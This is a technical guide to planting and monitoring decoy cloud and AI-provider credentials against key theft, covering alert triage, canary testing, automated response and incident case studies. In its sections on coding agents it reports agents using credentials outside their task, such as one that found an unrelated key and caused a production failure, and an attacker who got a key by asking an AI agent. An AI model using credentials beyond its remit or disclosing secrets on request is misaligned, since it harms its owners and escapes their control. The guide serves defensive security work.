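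An owner with physical access can check such figures against an external power meter, which the malware can't alter. Eight GPUs with these false readings would appear to draw at most 1,600 watts, while eight A100s at full load can draw about 3,200. Cloud customers can't read the meter, but they can check the cloud company's network records, which the intruder can't alter either unless he has rights in the account. A GPU server usually has few reasons to contact new addresses, so a connection to a mining pool stands out even if the load looks normal.

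Attackers can also stop the readings altogether. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw in Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, which passes GPU readings to monitoring systems. In October 2026, the flaw left hundreds of exposed servers open to this attack without a login. A chart with no data can look much like that of an idle machine, so the owner needs alerts for missing readings as well as high ones.

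## Judging whether an alert means theft

Several things besides theft can set off a canary credential, and some of them happen regularly. Vendors nonetheless often present canaries as free of the false alarms that tripwires on real accounts produce. Tracebit describes the first call made with a canary key as "proof the key is compromised". CISA was more accurate when it wrote, in September 2026 guidance quoted in Tracebit's *CISA's new decoy guidance*, that any interaction "strongly suggests malicious or otherwise unauthorized activity".

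### What sets off a canary without a thief

The best-documented cause of alerts without theft is software that searches for leaked keys and tests the ones it finds. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that an owner's TruffleHog scan will set off AWS and Slack canaries. Thinkst attaches a similar note to alerts that appear to come from GitHub's secret scanner and has another for the Semgrep Secrets scanner. If the canary is in public code, the most common triggers are GitGuardian's monitoring service and AWS's internal scans.

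Employees can also set off alerts. At Grafana Labs, a handful of them were poking around and triggered canaries that the company had not yet announced. The security team asked why they had tried the credentials and quickly classed the alerts as harmless. Hired penetration testers trigger canaries too. Thinkst's founder, Haroon Meer, thinks canaries are as likely to catch them as to catch real attackers (Krebs on Security, 2023).

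Making a backup doesn't set off an AWS canary, because copying a file doesn't use the key inside it. An alert could come later if a scanner reads the backup or someone restores it to a machine where a program uses the key, though there don't appear to be any published cases of this. Backups are more likely to mislead investigators about where the key was stolen. GitGuardian can name the compromised machine in an alert because it records where it planted each canary, but the thief may have found the key in a copy of that machine's files stored somewhere else.

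### When the organisation's own coding agent tries the key

AI coding agents sometimes use credentials that nobody told them to use. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a laptop already signed in to AWS. The agent needed details of the AWS environment, so it started running commands with the engineer's login. A gateway made by HYPR, which sells identity software, blocked the request. Because the agent used a login that was already open, it might never have tried a canary stored under another name.

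A case at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, is closer to what would set off a canary. Aembit reports that a coding agent ran into a credential error and searched its workspace for a key that worked. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it on Railway, a cloud hosting company, which led to a serious production failure. If the agent had found a canary key first, it would probably have tried it.

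Both incidents involved real credentials. The evidence that agents set off canaries is less direct. Tracebit says security teams keep asking whether an alert came from a developer's agent or an attacker's. Its customers can now list approved agents, and Tracebit labels alerts involving AI as "Sanctioned" or "Unsanctioned". A "Sanctioned" label doesn't rule out theft, because a thief can use the same agent, such as Claude Code.

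An alert caused by the organisation's own agent is a false alarm about theft, but it shows that the agent used a credential outside its task, and next time it may pick a real one. *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* (Zeltser, 2026) suggests using decoys to find unapproved agents and approved ones that go beyond their limits. The owner should record these alerts in a separate category and check what else the agent read or used in the same session.

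Other security alerts from the same laptop may not show who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Sophos examined a week of data from June 2026 and found coding agents setting off rules written to catch human intruders. During ordinary work, the agents had decrypted passwords saved in browsers and listed the contents of Windows' credential store.

### Reading the evidence in an alert

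A GitGuardian alert gives the country of the caller's IP address in addition to the details in AWS's log, and the owner's register shows where and when the canary was planted. The table lists the pattern to expect from each kind of caller, though every pattern will have exceptions.

| Caller | Address | Client and first call | Timing | Other canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own secret scanner | The scanner's usual one | The scanner's name; an identity check | During a scheduled scan | Those in every place it scans |
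| Colleague | Office, home or VPN | Often AWS's command-line tool; any call | Usually working hours | Often just one |
| Own coding agent | A developer's machine | Often AWS's command-line tool; a call that fits the task | During a session, often after an error | Others on that machine |
| Thief | Usually unfamiliar | Anything, including a secret scanner | Seconds to weeks after the theft | Others from the same file |

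An alert's source address can't settle whether a key was stolen. A colleague using a VPN, which hides the real address, may appear at an unfamiliar one, and an intruder who controls an employee's laptop will appear to be in the office. Some AWS alerts show only the name of an AWS service instead of an address. Thinkst explains that this happens when the service itself made the call, which can result from someone running enumerate-iam, a tool that tries many calls to find out what a key allows. Thinkst advises treating the key as compromised, so an Amazon name isn't a reason to dismiss the alert as a routine scan.

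**Client software.** The thieves hrbrmstr recorded used Go-http-client and axios, general programming tools that an employee's script might also use. TruffleHog's name is just as ambiguous. The intruder at Grafana Labs used it to test stolen keys, and the company then used it to audit its own repositories. Red Canary, which monitors other companies' systems for intrusions, wrote a detector for TruffleHog that exposed an attacker in a customer's AWS account in less than a month. In *TruffleHog user agent observed in AWS*, Datadog advises the owner to find out first whether the organisation uses the tool. If it does, the owner still has to confirm that the organisation ran this scan.

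Scanners and thieves both make identity checks, so an identity check as the first call does little to distinguish them. A prompt to Amazon's cheapest model or a query about email limits is much harder to explain as a scan. Alerts from Thinkst's decoy tool server for AI agents include the name of any tool the caller tried, such as fetch_kubeconfig, which seems to offer access to a Kubernetes cluster (Thinkst, 2026). A connection without a tool call may mean only that an agent loaded the configuration file automatically.

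If a server creates a new key for each visitor, use within seconds is strong evidence that the visitor or an accomplice stole it. Use within seconds is weaker evidence if an employee planted the key by hand, because that employee may be testing it. Once a key has been in place for months, its age is less useful than what else was happening at the time of the call, such as a scheduled scan or a coding agent's session.

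**Other canaries.** A thief who tests every credential in a file will set off all the canaries in it, as will a scanner, but the organisation's own scanner will usually also set off canaries in other repositories. Grafana Labs warns that Thinkst's platform groups later alerts with the first until someone acknowledges it, so staff can miss a second caller at a different IP address.

Here is an invented alert, with the relevant details from the register:

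```
Canary:        112, in the private repository "billing"
Planted:       3 March
Used:          9 June, 02:04
Address:       203.0.113.24
Client:        TruffleHog
Call:          GetCallerIdentity (accepted)
Other alerts:  canary 113, also in "billing", at 02:04
```

The alert's time and software match the TruffleHog scan that the organisation runs on all its repositories at 02:00 every night, which could have led a hurried reader to close it as a false alarm. However, the alert didn't come from the scanner's usual address, 198.51.100.8, and none of the canaries in the other repositories has gone off. The owner should check whether the scanner has moved and whether its log shows a scan of "billing" at 02:04. If neither explains the alert and no employee was running TruffleHog, someone has probably copied the repository.

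### How many alerts are real

Nobody seems to have published a reliable rate of false alarms for canary credentials. Tracebit's customer Synthesia, which makes AI video software, reports a "very low" rate but gives no number. An owner can estimate the share of alerts that are real from two figures:

share = thefts detected ÷ (thefts detected + accidental triggers)

Suppose canaries detect one theft a year and go off by accident twice a year. Then 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or a third, of the alerts are real. If most of the accidents come from the organisation's own scanners, excluding those scanners might cut accidents to 0.2 a year. The share of alerts that are real would then rise to 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83%. Each event should count once, even if a single scan sets off 40 canaries.

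| Situation | Thefts detected a year | Accidents a year | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Own scanners excluded | 1 | 0.2 | 83% |
| All TruffleHog alerts excluded, and half of thieves use TruffleHog | 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% |
| Own scanners excluded, but one theft in ten years | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |

A high share of real alerts can be misleading. In the third row, most of the remaining alerts are real, but the owner now misses half of the thefts. Thinkst offers a button to ignore alerts that look like TruffleHog scans. An owner should check whether it excludes one known address or anything that resembles TruffleHog before using it, because a broad exclusion could have hidden the intruder at Grafana Labs.

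Even excluding a single address from alerts carries some risk. A scanner that reads every repository is a valuable target, and an intruder who tested keys from its excluded address would trigger no alert. GitGuardian lets customers either label events from a known address or ignore them, and warns that ignoring them could hide unauthorised use. Labelling is better unless there are too many alerts to read, which is not the case at three events a year.

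The share of alerts caused by theft is only a starting point for judging a particular alert. Suppose 90% of thefts but only 5% of accidents involve an unfamiliar address in a data centre. With one theft and two accidents a year, the owner should expect 0.9 thefts and 0.1 accidents (2 × 0.05) a year from such addresses. An alert from such an address is therefore 90% likely to mean theft, even though only a third of all alerts do.

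### Someone who sets off a canary on purpose

An intruder who recognises a canary might use it to send the security team to the wrong machine while he works elsewhere. A prankster might trigger one to make the owner replace dozens of keys, which can interrupt real services. There don't appear to be any published cases of either, but both are easy, and more tempting if the owner's response is automatic.

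An alert that someone sets off deliberately still reveals a leak. AWS accepts a call only if the caller signs it with the key's secret, so whoever made the call must have obtained the secret, directly or from someone else. Unless the canary was somewhere public, that person could also have obtained the secrets stored beside it. Decoy web addresses and hostnames provide weaker evidence, because anyone who learns one can trigger it without having seen the file that contained it.

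The number of calls made with a canary key adds little evidence. A thousand calls with one key from a hundred countries may all come from one person, and they still point to a single leaked file. If several canaries from unrelated places trigger alerts together, the intruder has wide access or has found a store that contains copies of all of them, such as a backup.

Grafana Labs advises keeping a triggered canary for the investigation and putting a new one in its place. Further calls with the old key then show only that somebody still has it, while a call with the new key is evidence of a new theft.

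A prankster inside the organisation is harder to identify, because an employee who can read the file can use the key from a private VPN and look like an outsider. Logs of who opened the file may help, and so may giving each reader a different canary. Telling staff about canaries reduces accidental alerts, but Grafana Labs points out that it can also tip off attackers and that a silent rollout is better for catching insiders.

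### Why a canary may stay silent

Synthesia's security team treats the absence of alerts as a sign that its coding agents don't use secrets they come across. That is reasonable only if the canaries work and the agents can find them. A canary can fail for months without anyone noticing:

- **The key has expired.** Temporary AWS credentials soon stop working if the renewal software fails. Someone may also have deleted a permanent key while tidying up the account.
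- **The log route is broken.** Trend Micro's instructions for a home-made alert use a filter that matches one specific key ID. If the owner replaces the key and forgets the filter, nobody will hear about the new key's use. An outage in the monitoring system or an abandoned chat channel has the same effect.
- **The inventory is out of date.** The file may have disappeared when someone rebuilt the machine. Or the canary may still be there but missing from the register, so that an alert arrives and nobody knows which secrets to replace.

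How much silence should reassure an owner depends on the chance that a theft would have raised an alert. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that someone stole a file this year, and the canaries in it have a 59% chance of detecting the theft, as in the earlier example of three canaries among 40 secrets. If no alert arrives, the chance of theft falls to:

0.10 × 0.41 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.41) ≈ 4%

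If the log route is broken, the chance stays at 10%, though the owner sees exactly the same silence.

### Testing every canary

The only way to know that a canary works is to use it. The owner should test each one after planting it and after any change to the logging or the alert rules, then repeat the test on a schedule, perhaps every three months. For an AWS canary, the test takes a few minutes:

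1. Go to the place where the canary should be, and use the key found there. Testing a copy from somewhere else would not reveal that the file has disappeared.
2. Note the time, then make an identity check and a call that AWS should refuse, in a region the organisation rarely uses. If the canary is in a profile called "backup", the commands could be:

```
date -u
aws sts get-caller-identity --profile backup
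aws bedrock list-foundation-models \
  --region eu-west-1 --profile backup
```

3. Check the replies. The first call should return the canary's account and username, and the second should fail with an "access denied" error. If the identity check fails, the key has probably expired or someone has deleted it. If the second call succeeds, the key has permissions it shouldn't have.
4. Measure the delay until the person on duty sees the alert, because a message that reaches an unwatched channel hasn't alerted anyone. About five minutes is normal for a self-built canary. Some tests should take place at night or on a weekend.
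5. Ask a colleague who didn't run the test to work out where the canary is, using only the alert and the register. Compare the answer with the real location, and check that the alert has the right address, client and calls.
6. Record the test and acknowledge the alert, so that the platform doesn't group a real one with it.

Provider and gateway canaries need the same test, but with a different call for each. For an OpenAI key that can access only one cheap model, the test is to send a short prompt and wait for it to appear in the usage figures.

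An organisation with thousands of canaries will need a script to test them all. Until it has one, it can test a random sample to check for a widespread problem. If 5% of the canaries are broken, a test of 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a test of 60 has a 95% chance. The full test is still needed to find every broken canary.

These tests show that a canary works when someone uses it, but not whether an intruder would find it and try it. *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026) summarises CISA guidance that recommends testing decoys with simulated attacks as well. What the testers know beforehand affects the result. According to Tracebit, the software company Cresta told its penetration testers that canaries were in place, and the testers doubled the length of their engagement. An owner who wants to know how an unsuspecting thief would behave should not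 tell the testers about the canaries.

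## Automating the response to an alert

When a canary credential triggers an alert, the automated response has to cover everything the thief could have read. The thief presumably also took the real keys stored beside the canary and may already be testing them. The canary itself can stay active, because it never had any permissions and disabling it would achieve almost nothing.

### A record of what lies beside each canary

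The register described earlier gives each canary's location. To act on an alert, software also needs a list of the real secrets at that location, the machines that hold them, the programs that depend on them and the people responsible. Grafana Labs puts the owner, environment and location of each canary in the reminder text that Thinkst includes in its alerts. The list of real secrets is better kept in a separate inventory, because an alert may appear in chat channels that many people can read.

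Here is an invented record for canary 112, the one in the "billing" repository:

```yaml
canary: 112
location: private repository "billing"
readers: 14 developers, build machine 6, nightly backup
neighbours:
  - secret: OpenAI key "invoice-reader"
    first_step: cut the project's rate limit to a tenth
    if_disabled: invoices wait in a queue
    disable_without_asking: yes
  - secret: AWS key of user "payments-upload"
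    first_step: save its activity log
    if_disabled: customers cannot pay
    disable_without_asking: no
call: security on-call, then the payments team
```

The "disable_without_asking" lines matter most because they let the owner decide in advance, with time to think, which keys the software may disable at any hour. The record needs only the keys' names or IDs.

The list of secrets to replace should include every one the thief could have reached, even if there is no sign that he took it. The theft of Grafana Labs' repositories in May 2026 began with a credential that staff had failed to replace. The security news site teiss reports that the company had initially thought a compromised GitHub workflow was unaffected. A list of every secret the infected build machines could reach would probably have included that workflow's token.

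A secret scanner can rebuild the list every night, as long as it doesn't test the keys it finds, because testing would set off the canaries. TruffleHog has an option to switch testing off.

### The sequence, step by step

The program that responds to an alert, called the responder here, can safely take some steps on its own. Which steps are safe depends on whether the owner can reverse them and who would be harmed if the alert were false.

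| Step | Can the owner undo it? | Who suffers if the alert is false? | Run without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive and merge alerts | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Add context | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Save evidence | Yes | Nobody, if few people can read the copies | Yes |
| Cap or slow spending | Yes | Users of the affected project | Yes, at limits set in advance |
| Deactivate neighbouring keys | Usually | Programs that use them | Only keys the record allows |
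| Delete neighbouring keys | No | The same programs, until someone replaces the keys | No |
| Isolate the machine | Yes | Its users | Laptops and build machines only |
| Issue new keys | Yes | Almost nobody | Yes, but only to clean machines |
| Tell the provider | No | Possibly the whole account, if the provider suspends it | No |
| Call a person | No | The person woken up | Yes, immediately |

**Receiving and merging alerts.** Grafana Labs sends Thinkst's alerts to its own incident software, which posts them in Slack and contacts the on-call security staff, then their managers. A thief who tests every credential in a file can set off several canaries within a second, so the automated responder should treat alerts from one location within, say, ten minutes as a single incident and act once. It should still show every new address and client, or staff may miss a second thief.

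The responder adds context to the alert by looking up the record, checking which other canaries have been triggered, and comparing the call with the organisation's scheduled scans. If the address, the time and the scanner's own log all match, it can leave the keys alone and only notify someone.

The responder should save evidence before changing any systems, because changes can destroy traces and the intruder may be deleting them too. Logs should already be going to a store that the intruder can't alter. When the alert arrives, the responder extends how long that store keeps them and copies the affected machine's disk. Shutting a machine down erases its memory, which may contain the thief's program, so a responder with the tools to copy the memory should do so before shutdown.

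**Capping spending.** The responder lowers the rate limit on each project that has a key in the record. Customers can change a project's request and token limits through software, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform*. This also slows the owner's own programs, but most keep running.

**Disabling the neighbouring secrets.** AWS lets an owner make a key inactive and reactivate it later, which is better than deleting it while the facts are uncertain. Deactivation doesn't cancel temporary credentials that the thief has already obtained with the key. If he used it to take on a role, the owner can attach this policy to the role, with the current time filled in:

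```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "DateLessThan": {
          "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-06-09T02:10:00Z"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

It blocks every temporary credential issued for the role before that time. Legitimate programs work again as soon as they fetch new credentials, which many do automatically. A thief who still controls the machine can fetch new ones too, so the owner also has to isolate the machine.

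The responder should then search the logs for anything the stolen identities have created. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes intruders who generated new access keys from employees' credentials, and others who created temporary credentials for more powerful service accounts. Disabling only the first key would have left these new keys and credentials working.

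**Isolating the machine.** An intruder who has stolen a key may also have access to the machine that held it. METR (2026) describes an attacker who spent about $600,000 of METR's AI credits. The attacker found a researcher's publicly exposed server and got the provider key by asking an AI agent running there for it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server, and so could have returned after METR revoked the provider key. A firewall rule that blocks all traffic except the investigators' isolates the machine, keeps the evidence intact, and is easy to remove.

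**Issuing new keys.** A new key sent to a compromised machine will soon be stolen too, so replacements should go to clean machines. Each program should have its own key, as Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) recommends, so that the next theft affects fewer programs. The keys can also be short-lived. AWS (2025) offers Bedrock keys that expire within 12 hours and lets an organisation limit the lifetime of longer-lasting ones. The owner should plant a new canary when issuing the new keys.

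The message to the provider should give the key's ID, the times and the addresses, but not the secret. METR told the AI company concerned and kept it informed during the response. An early report may help in a dispute over the bill, but it doesn't guarantee a reduction. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that the small company whose stolen key ran up $82,314 tried to negotiate relief from Google. The company said Google had offered no adjustment.

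**Calling a person.** Although this step is listed last, the call should go out as soon as the responder has merged the alerts. If nobody acknowledges it within five minutes, the software should call the next person.

### How far to go for each kind of alert

| What raised the alert | Automatic steps | Steps for a person to approve |
|---|---|---|
| One canary | Save evidence, slow spending, disable the keys that the record allows, call someone | Disable production keys, isolate a production machine |
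| Several canaries from one place | The same, and isolate the machine if it is a laptop or build machine | The same |
| Several canaries from unrelated places | The same in each place, and call a manager too | Disable every key in any store they share, pause deployments |
| Contact with a public decoy endpoint | Record it | Nothing in production |
| Contact with a decoy inside a private network | Save evidence from the calling machine, call someone | Isolate that machine |
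| A canary key presented to a decoy endpoint | As for one canary | As for one canary |

Several alerts from one file suggest that the caller is testing every credential in it, which makes it more urgent to protect the real secrets nearby. If canaries from apparently unrelated places are triggered together, their individual records may not identify the store they have in common, so a person has to look for it.

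Contact with a public decoy should not trigger changes in production. Ollure's four decoys received requests from about 33 new addresses a day, so an owner who replaced keys each time would be replacing them constantly. Contact can still prompt a harmless check that the organisation's real model servers aren't open to strangers. The owner may have a few hours to do this, because Pillar Security found that the silver.inc marketplace's tests came two to eight hours after public scans.

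### What a minute of delay costs

*Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) attributes two figures from Google's report to the same reseller, Jet Night: 500,000 requests in under eight hours and nearly $1 million in token costs. If the whole cost arose in those eight hours, the rate was about $125,000 an hour, or $2,100 a minute. Each request would then have cost up to $2, which is high but possible for the very long requests that coding agents send. The rate was lower if Jet Night had been using the account for longer.

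The table compares this rate with three slower ones and shows how much a thief would spend between the alert and the response.

| Case | Per minute | Response after 1 minute | After 5 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $1 million in 8 hours | $2,100 | $2,100 | $10,400 | $62,500 |
| $100,000 in a day, from Google's report | $69 | $69 | $350 | $2,100 |
| $82,314 in 48 hours | $29 | $29 | $140 | $860 |
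| METR, $600,000 in three weeks | $20 | $20 | $100 | $600 |

CloudTrail's usual delay of about five minutes would add $10,400 in the first case. Duggan points out that Google chose to publish its large cases and gave no averages, so the first row is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The calculation also assumes that the thief starts spending as soon as he tests the canary. If he holds the keys for resale, even a thirty-minute delay may cost nothing.

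Thefts can be faster than Jet Night's average of roughly 1,000 requests a minute, though. Business Standard (2026) describes an attack investigated by the security company CrowdStrike in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

A simple comparison shows when it pays to disable keys without waiting for a person. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, S the spending that a faster response prevents and C the cost of interrupting the owner's programs for nothing. Automatic action is cheaper if:

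p × S > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a third of alerts are real, and automation responds in one minute instead of thirty. At the Jet Night rate, automation prevents about $60,400 of spending per real alert, so it saves money if each false alarm costs less than about $30,200. At METR's rate, it prevents about $575, and the limit falls to under $290. An outage on almost any production key would cost more than that.

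Slowing the spending first avoids much of this dilemma. At the Jet Night rate, a thief spends $62,500 if a person takes thirty minutes to disable the key. If the responder cuts that rate to a tenth after one minute, the thief spends about $8,100. The person has time to look at the evidence, and a false alarm only slows programs instead of breaking them.

A slow response also gives an intruder time to gain more access. In the AWS intrusion of November 2025, a canary beside the first stolen key could have raised an alert five minutes after the theft, if the intruder had tested it at once. A response one minute later would have cut him off while he had only that key. Five minutes after the alert would have sounded, he had already run his own code with administrator rights, and after thirty he had created an administrator account. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment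 in 8 Minutes* (2026) reports that he used those rights to collect data including stored secrets, logs, internal data and source code. By then, the original record of secrets near the canary would have been far too short to cover what he had taken.

### Grafana Labs' Saturday morning

The best-documented response to a canary alert is the one at Grafana Labs in April 2025. *Lessons from that security incident when everything went wrong*, by Andersson and Moore, two of the company's security engineers, gives a timeline. On the evening of 25 April, an employee's change to a GitHub workflow let outsiders run commands with access to the company's secrets. An outside researcher reported the flaw, but the team that handles such reports hadn't got to it yet. At 04:30 the next morning, an attacker stole the secrets with Gato-X, a tool that finds and exploits weak workflows, by hiding a command in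 a branch name.

At 06:15 the attacker tested the stolen keys with TruffleHog and set off an AWS canary. Two members of the security team happened to notice the alert on their phones. The company opened a formal incident at 08:00 and by 11:00 had started to work out the full extent of the theft.

According to Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (28 April 2025), staff removed the vulnerable workflow, disabled all workflows in public repositories and replaced every exposed token. They then checked, by hand and with TruffleHog, that the old tokens no longer worked. The attacker had used one stolen credential to repeat the attack on four private repositories, and had deleted the copy of the code used in the first attack. Grafana Labs could still reconstruct the events because it kept its own copy of GitHub's logs.

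Grafana Labs also paused all deployments. According to its review of 16 May, also titled *Grafana security update* (2025), this delayed the announcement of the incident because the company's website depends on the same automated system as its software. Someone eventually posted the announcement by hand. An organisation that plans to pause deployments needs another way to publish warnings and urgent repairs.

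Grafana Labs later claimed that it contained the intrusion within minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the 105 minutes that passed between the alert and the opening of a formal incident. Staff may have begun work before they opened the incident, or the company may have counted from when they opened it. The canary gave the company an early warning, but a person still had to notice it. At the Jet Night rate, 105 minutes would have cost about $219,000.

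### A company that replaced every key

In a case from May 2026, an organisation couldn't tell which keys a theft had affected. JetStream Security's *LLM Keys Are Being Targeted. Are You Protected?* (2026) describes the organisation as a customer whose employee asked Google's AI how to update Anthropic's command-line tools. The answer linked to a copy of the Claude website. The employee ran the command given there, which installed malware that stole keys within minutes.

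The employee's computer held keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Bedrock, some shared with the rest of the team. After discovering the theft, the company replaced every model key that its developers and agents used. JetStream reports a "significant loss of productivity" and effects on production systems, but gives no figures.

No canary was involved, and one on that computer might not have prevented the disruption. It would have alerted the company that someone was using the stolen keys. To avoid replacing its other keys, the company would also have needed a record of which keys were on that computer, and separate keys for each person and program, because replacing a shared key interrupts everyone who uses it.

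JetStream recommends virtual keys, which a gateway issues in place of the real provider keys and can cancel one at a time. JetStream sells such a product, but its reasoning is sound and applies to any gateway that issues virtual keys. But the gateway becomes more valuable to thieves, and if someone breaks into it, the owner still has to replace all the provider keys.

### What providers do without being asked

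#### AWS's quarantine policy

When AWS learns that someone has exposed an IAM user's key, it can attach a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3 to the user. The current version, last edited on 16 March 2026, blocks nearly 100 actions, including running Bedrock models, accepting the terms for new ones, starting machines, creating users or keys, and changing the code of Lambda functions. Sysdig's *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (2024) reports that AWS added the Bedrock restrictions in October 2024, about five months after Sysdig described LLMjacking.

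The policy leaves the key active. It doesn't block reading from Secrets Manager or Parameter Store, or taking on another role, so a thief whose key has those permissions can still use them. It does block reading files from storage and writing logs, so a program that does either with the quarantined key will fail, although AWS says the policy isn't meant to affect existing resources. The user also can't delete or replace its own keys, so an administrator has to do it.

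An owner can attach the same policy to a neighbouring identity, which is quicker than writing a new one during an emergency. If AWS attaches it first, the owner should treat that as an alert. Datadog has a ready-made rule for detecting this, called *The AWS managed policy AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantine has been attached*.

AWS can act only on leaks it knows about. A key copied from a private laptop may never appear in public, and reports from outsiders can be slow. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a project by the security researcher Silas Cutler that finds exposed keys and reports them to the companies that issued them. Google and OpenAI accept its reports automatically, while Amazon and Microsoft require an email or a web form.

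#### Deactivation of keys found on GitHub

GitHub searches public repositories for keys and forwards any it finds to the companies that issued them. It added Anthropic's keys to this search in August 2024 (GitHub, 2024). Anthropic automatically deactivates the keys that GitHub reports, then emails the owner. Deactivation can save the owner a large bill, but any program that relies on the key stops working without notice.

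The service doesn't forward keys from private repositories, which GitHub scans only for customers who pay for that feature. It therefore doesn't help with most of the thefts that canaries detect, because those thieves take keys from private repositories, laptops or servers.

#### Spending limits

Hard spending limits are usually optional. OpenAI offers one for the whole organisation as well as the project limit described earlier, and its *Spend limits* warns that reaching either can interrupt production. An older description of project budgets, quoted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, said that requests would continue after the budget ran out, so anyone who set a budget some time ago should check whether "Enforce a hard limit" is on.

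Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes similar limits for an organisation or a workspace, and Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a monthly limit per workspace. Some accounts have no such option. METR couldn't set a limit on its stolen key at the time, and because the AI company had given METR free credits, no bill drew attention to the theft.

A monthly limit must allow for a month of normal work, so if a company usually spends $30,000 a month, a thief who starts on the first day can spend nearly that much before the limit stops him. The company's own programs then stop too, until someone raises the limit or the month ends. A daily limit of $1,500 would reduce both the loss and the downtime. Anthropic supplies a gateway that supports daily limits for each developer and checks them on every request.

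For Bedrock, an organisation can prepare a service control policy (SCP) and attach it only in an emergency. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes one that blocks the creation and use of Bedrock's long-term keys, and another that allows only named models. Removing the policy restores access. Blocking long-term keys makes every legitimate program that uses one fail, so a person should decide whether to attach that policy.

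### How an automated response can go wrong

An automated responder can set off its own alarms. If it runs TruffleHog to check that the old keys no longer work, TruffleHog will test the canaries too, and the responder may treat those tests as a new theft and start again. Disabling real keys could also trigger an alert, because a coding agent whose key fails may try a canary instead. The responder should act only once per location in each incident, and stop for approval after disabling a set number of keys in an hour. Alerts should continue to arrive after it stops.

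To disable a provider key, the responder needs a more powerful one. GitGuardian's *Claude API Key* describes a tool that can deactivate a leaked Anthropic key, but only with an administrator's key from the same organisation. Software also needs an administrator's key to change OpenAI's rate limits. Anyone who takes over the responder gets these administrator keys, which are more useful to an attacker than most of the keys the responder protects.

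The responder should run in a separate account with no public address. The part that holds the administrator's keys can be a very small program that accepts only one instruction, to disable a key on a fixed list. On AWS, the owner can allow the responder to attach only one specific denial policy. An intruder who controlled the responder could then cause an outage but not gain permissions. Anthropic advises giving each automated program its own administrator key for the gateway, so the audit log shows which program made a change.

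If all repositories share one canary, a very large number of real keys are stored alongside it. If the automated responder disables them all, a curious employee who tries the canary can halt the company, as can anyone who triggers it on purpose. The responder should slow spending on all of these keys but let a person decide whether to disable them, starting with the most expensive and most powerful.

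Replacing credentials takes a long time, even when the work is well organised. In a 2026 incident, Grafana Labs suspended or replaced the credentials it knew were affected within two hours of confirming the break-in. But it took nearly 30 hours to deal with every credential the intruder might have reached, and more than a week to begin lifting its freeze on code changes.

A service taken offline should also stay offline until someone has checked it. METR took most of its public services offline in May 2026 after a warning that attackers were targeting it. A few days later, it restored one that still had an undiscovered bug, though it found no sign that the attackers had used the bug.

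An automated response can reveal to an intruder that he has been detected. If every real key stops working a minute after he tries a particular AWS key, he can guess that the AWS key was a canary, and he may then avoid similar keys elsewhere in the organisation. Error messages can also tip him off. When a project reaches OpenAI's hard limit, the error message gives the spending limit as the cause, whereas a lower rate limit produces the kind of error that any busy customer sees. This is another reason to slow the intruder down before cutting him off.

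### Cutting the thief off or watching him

Some investigators prefer to leave an intruder alone until they know everything he controls. If they disable one key while he has three others, he learns that they have noticed him, and may hide better or do more damage before they lock him out. Grafana Labs' missed credential in 2026 shows that an incomplete clean-up can leave an intruder with access while the owner believes the problem is over.

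When model access is stolen, the owner can calculate how much it costs to watch the thief. A budget of $1,000 would cover 50 minutes at METR's rate but only 29 seconds at Jet Night's. During that time, the thief might also use the model to attack other people under the owner's account. An intruder in a cloud account can create new identities faster than an investigator can list them.

Immediate restriction is therefore the better default for real keys. A short delay may be worth what it reveals if the key has a low limit that the provider enforces and gives no access to private data, and if somebody is watching and has set a time to stop. In April 2025 Grafana Labs thought its attacker meant to collect tokens for later use, and cited a Mandiant figure of 11 days as the average time between a credential theft and its exploitation. That average is a weak reason to delay, because a thief may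 test a key in ten seconds and could drain it the same afternoon.

The owner can keep watching the thief through the decoys after disabling the real keys. Each attempt to use the canary credential still triggers an alert, and a decoy endpoint still records what callers send. The thief may lose interest once the real keys stop working, but the decoys cost almost nothing to keep running.
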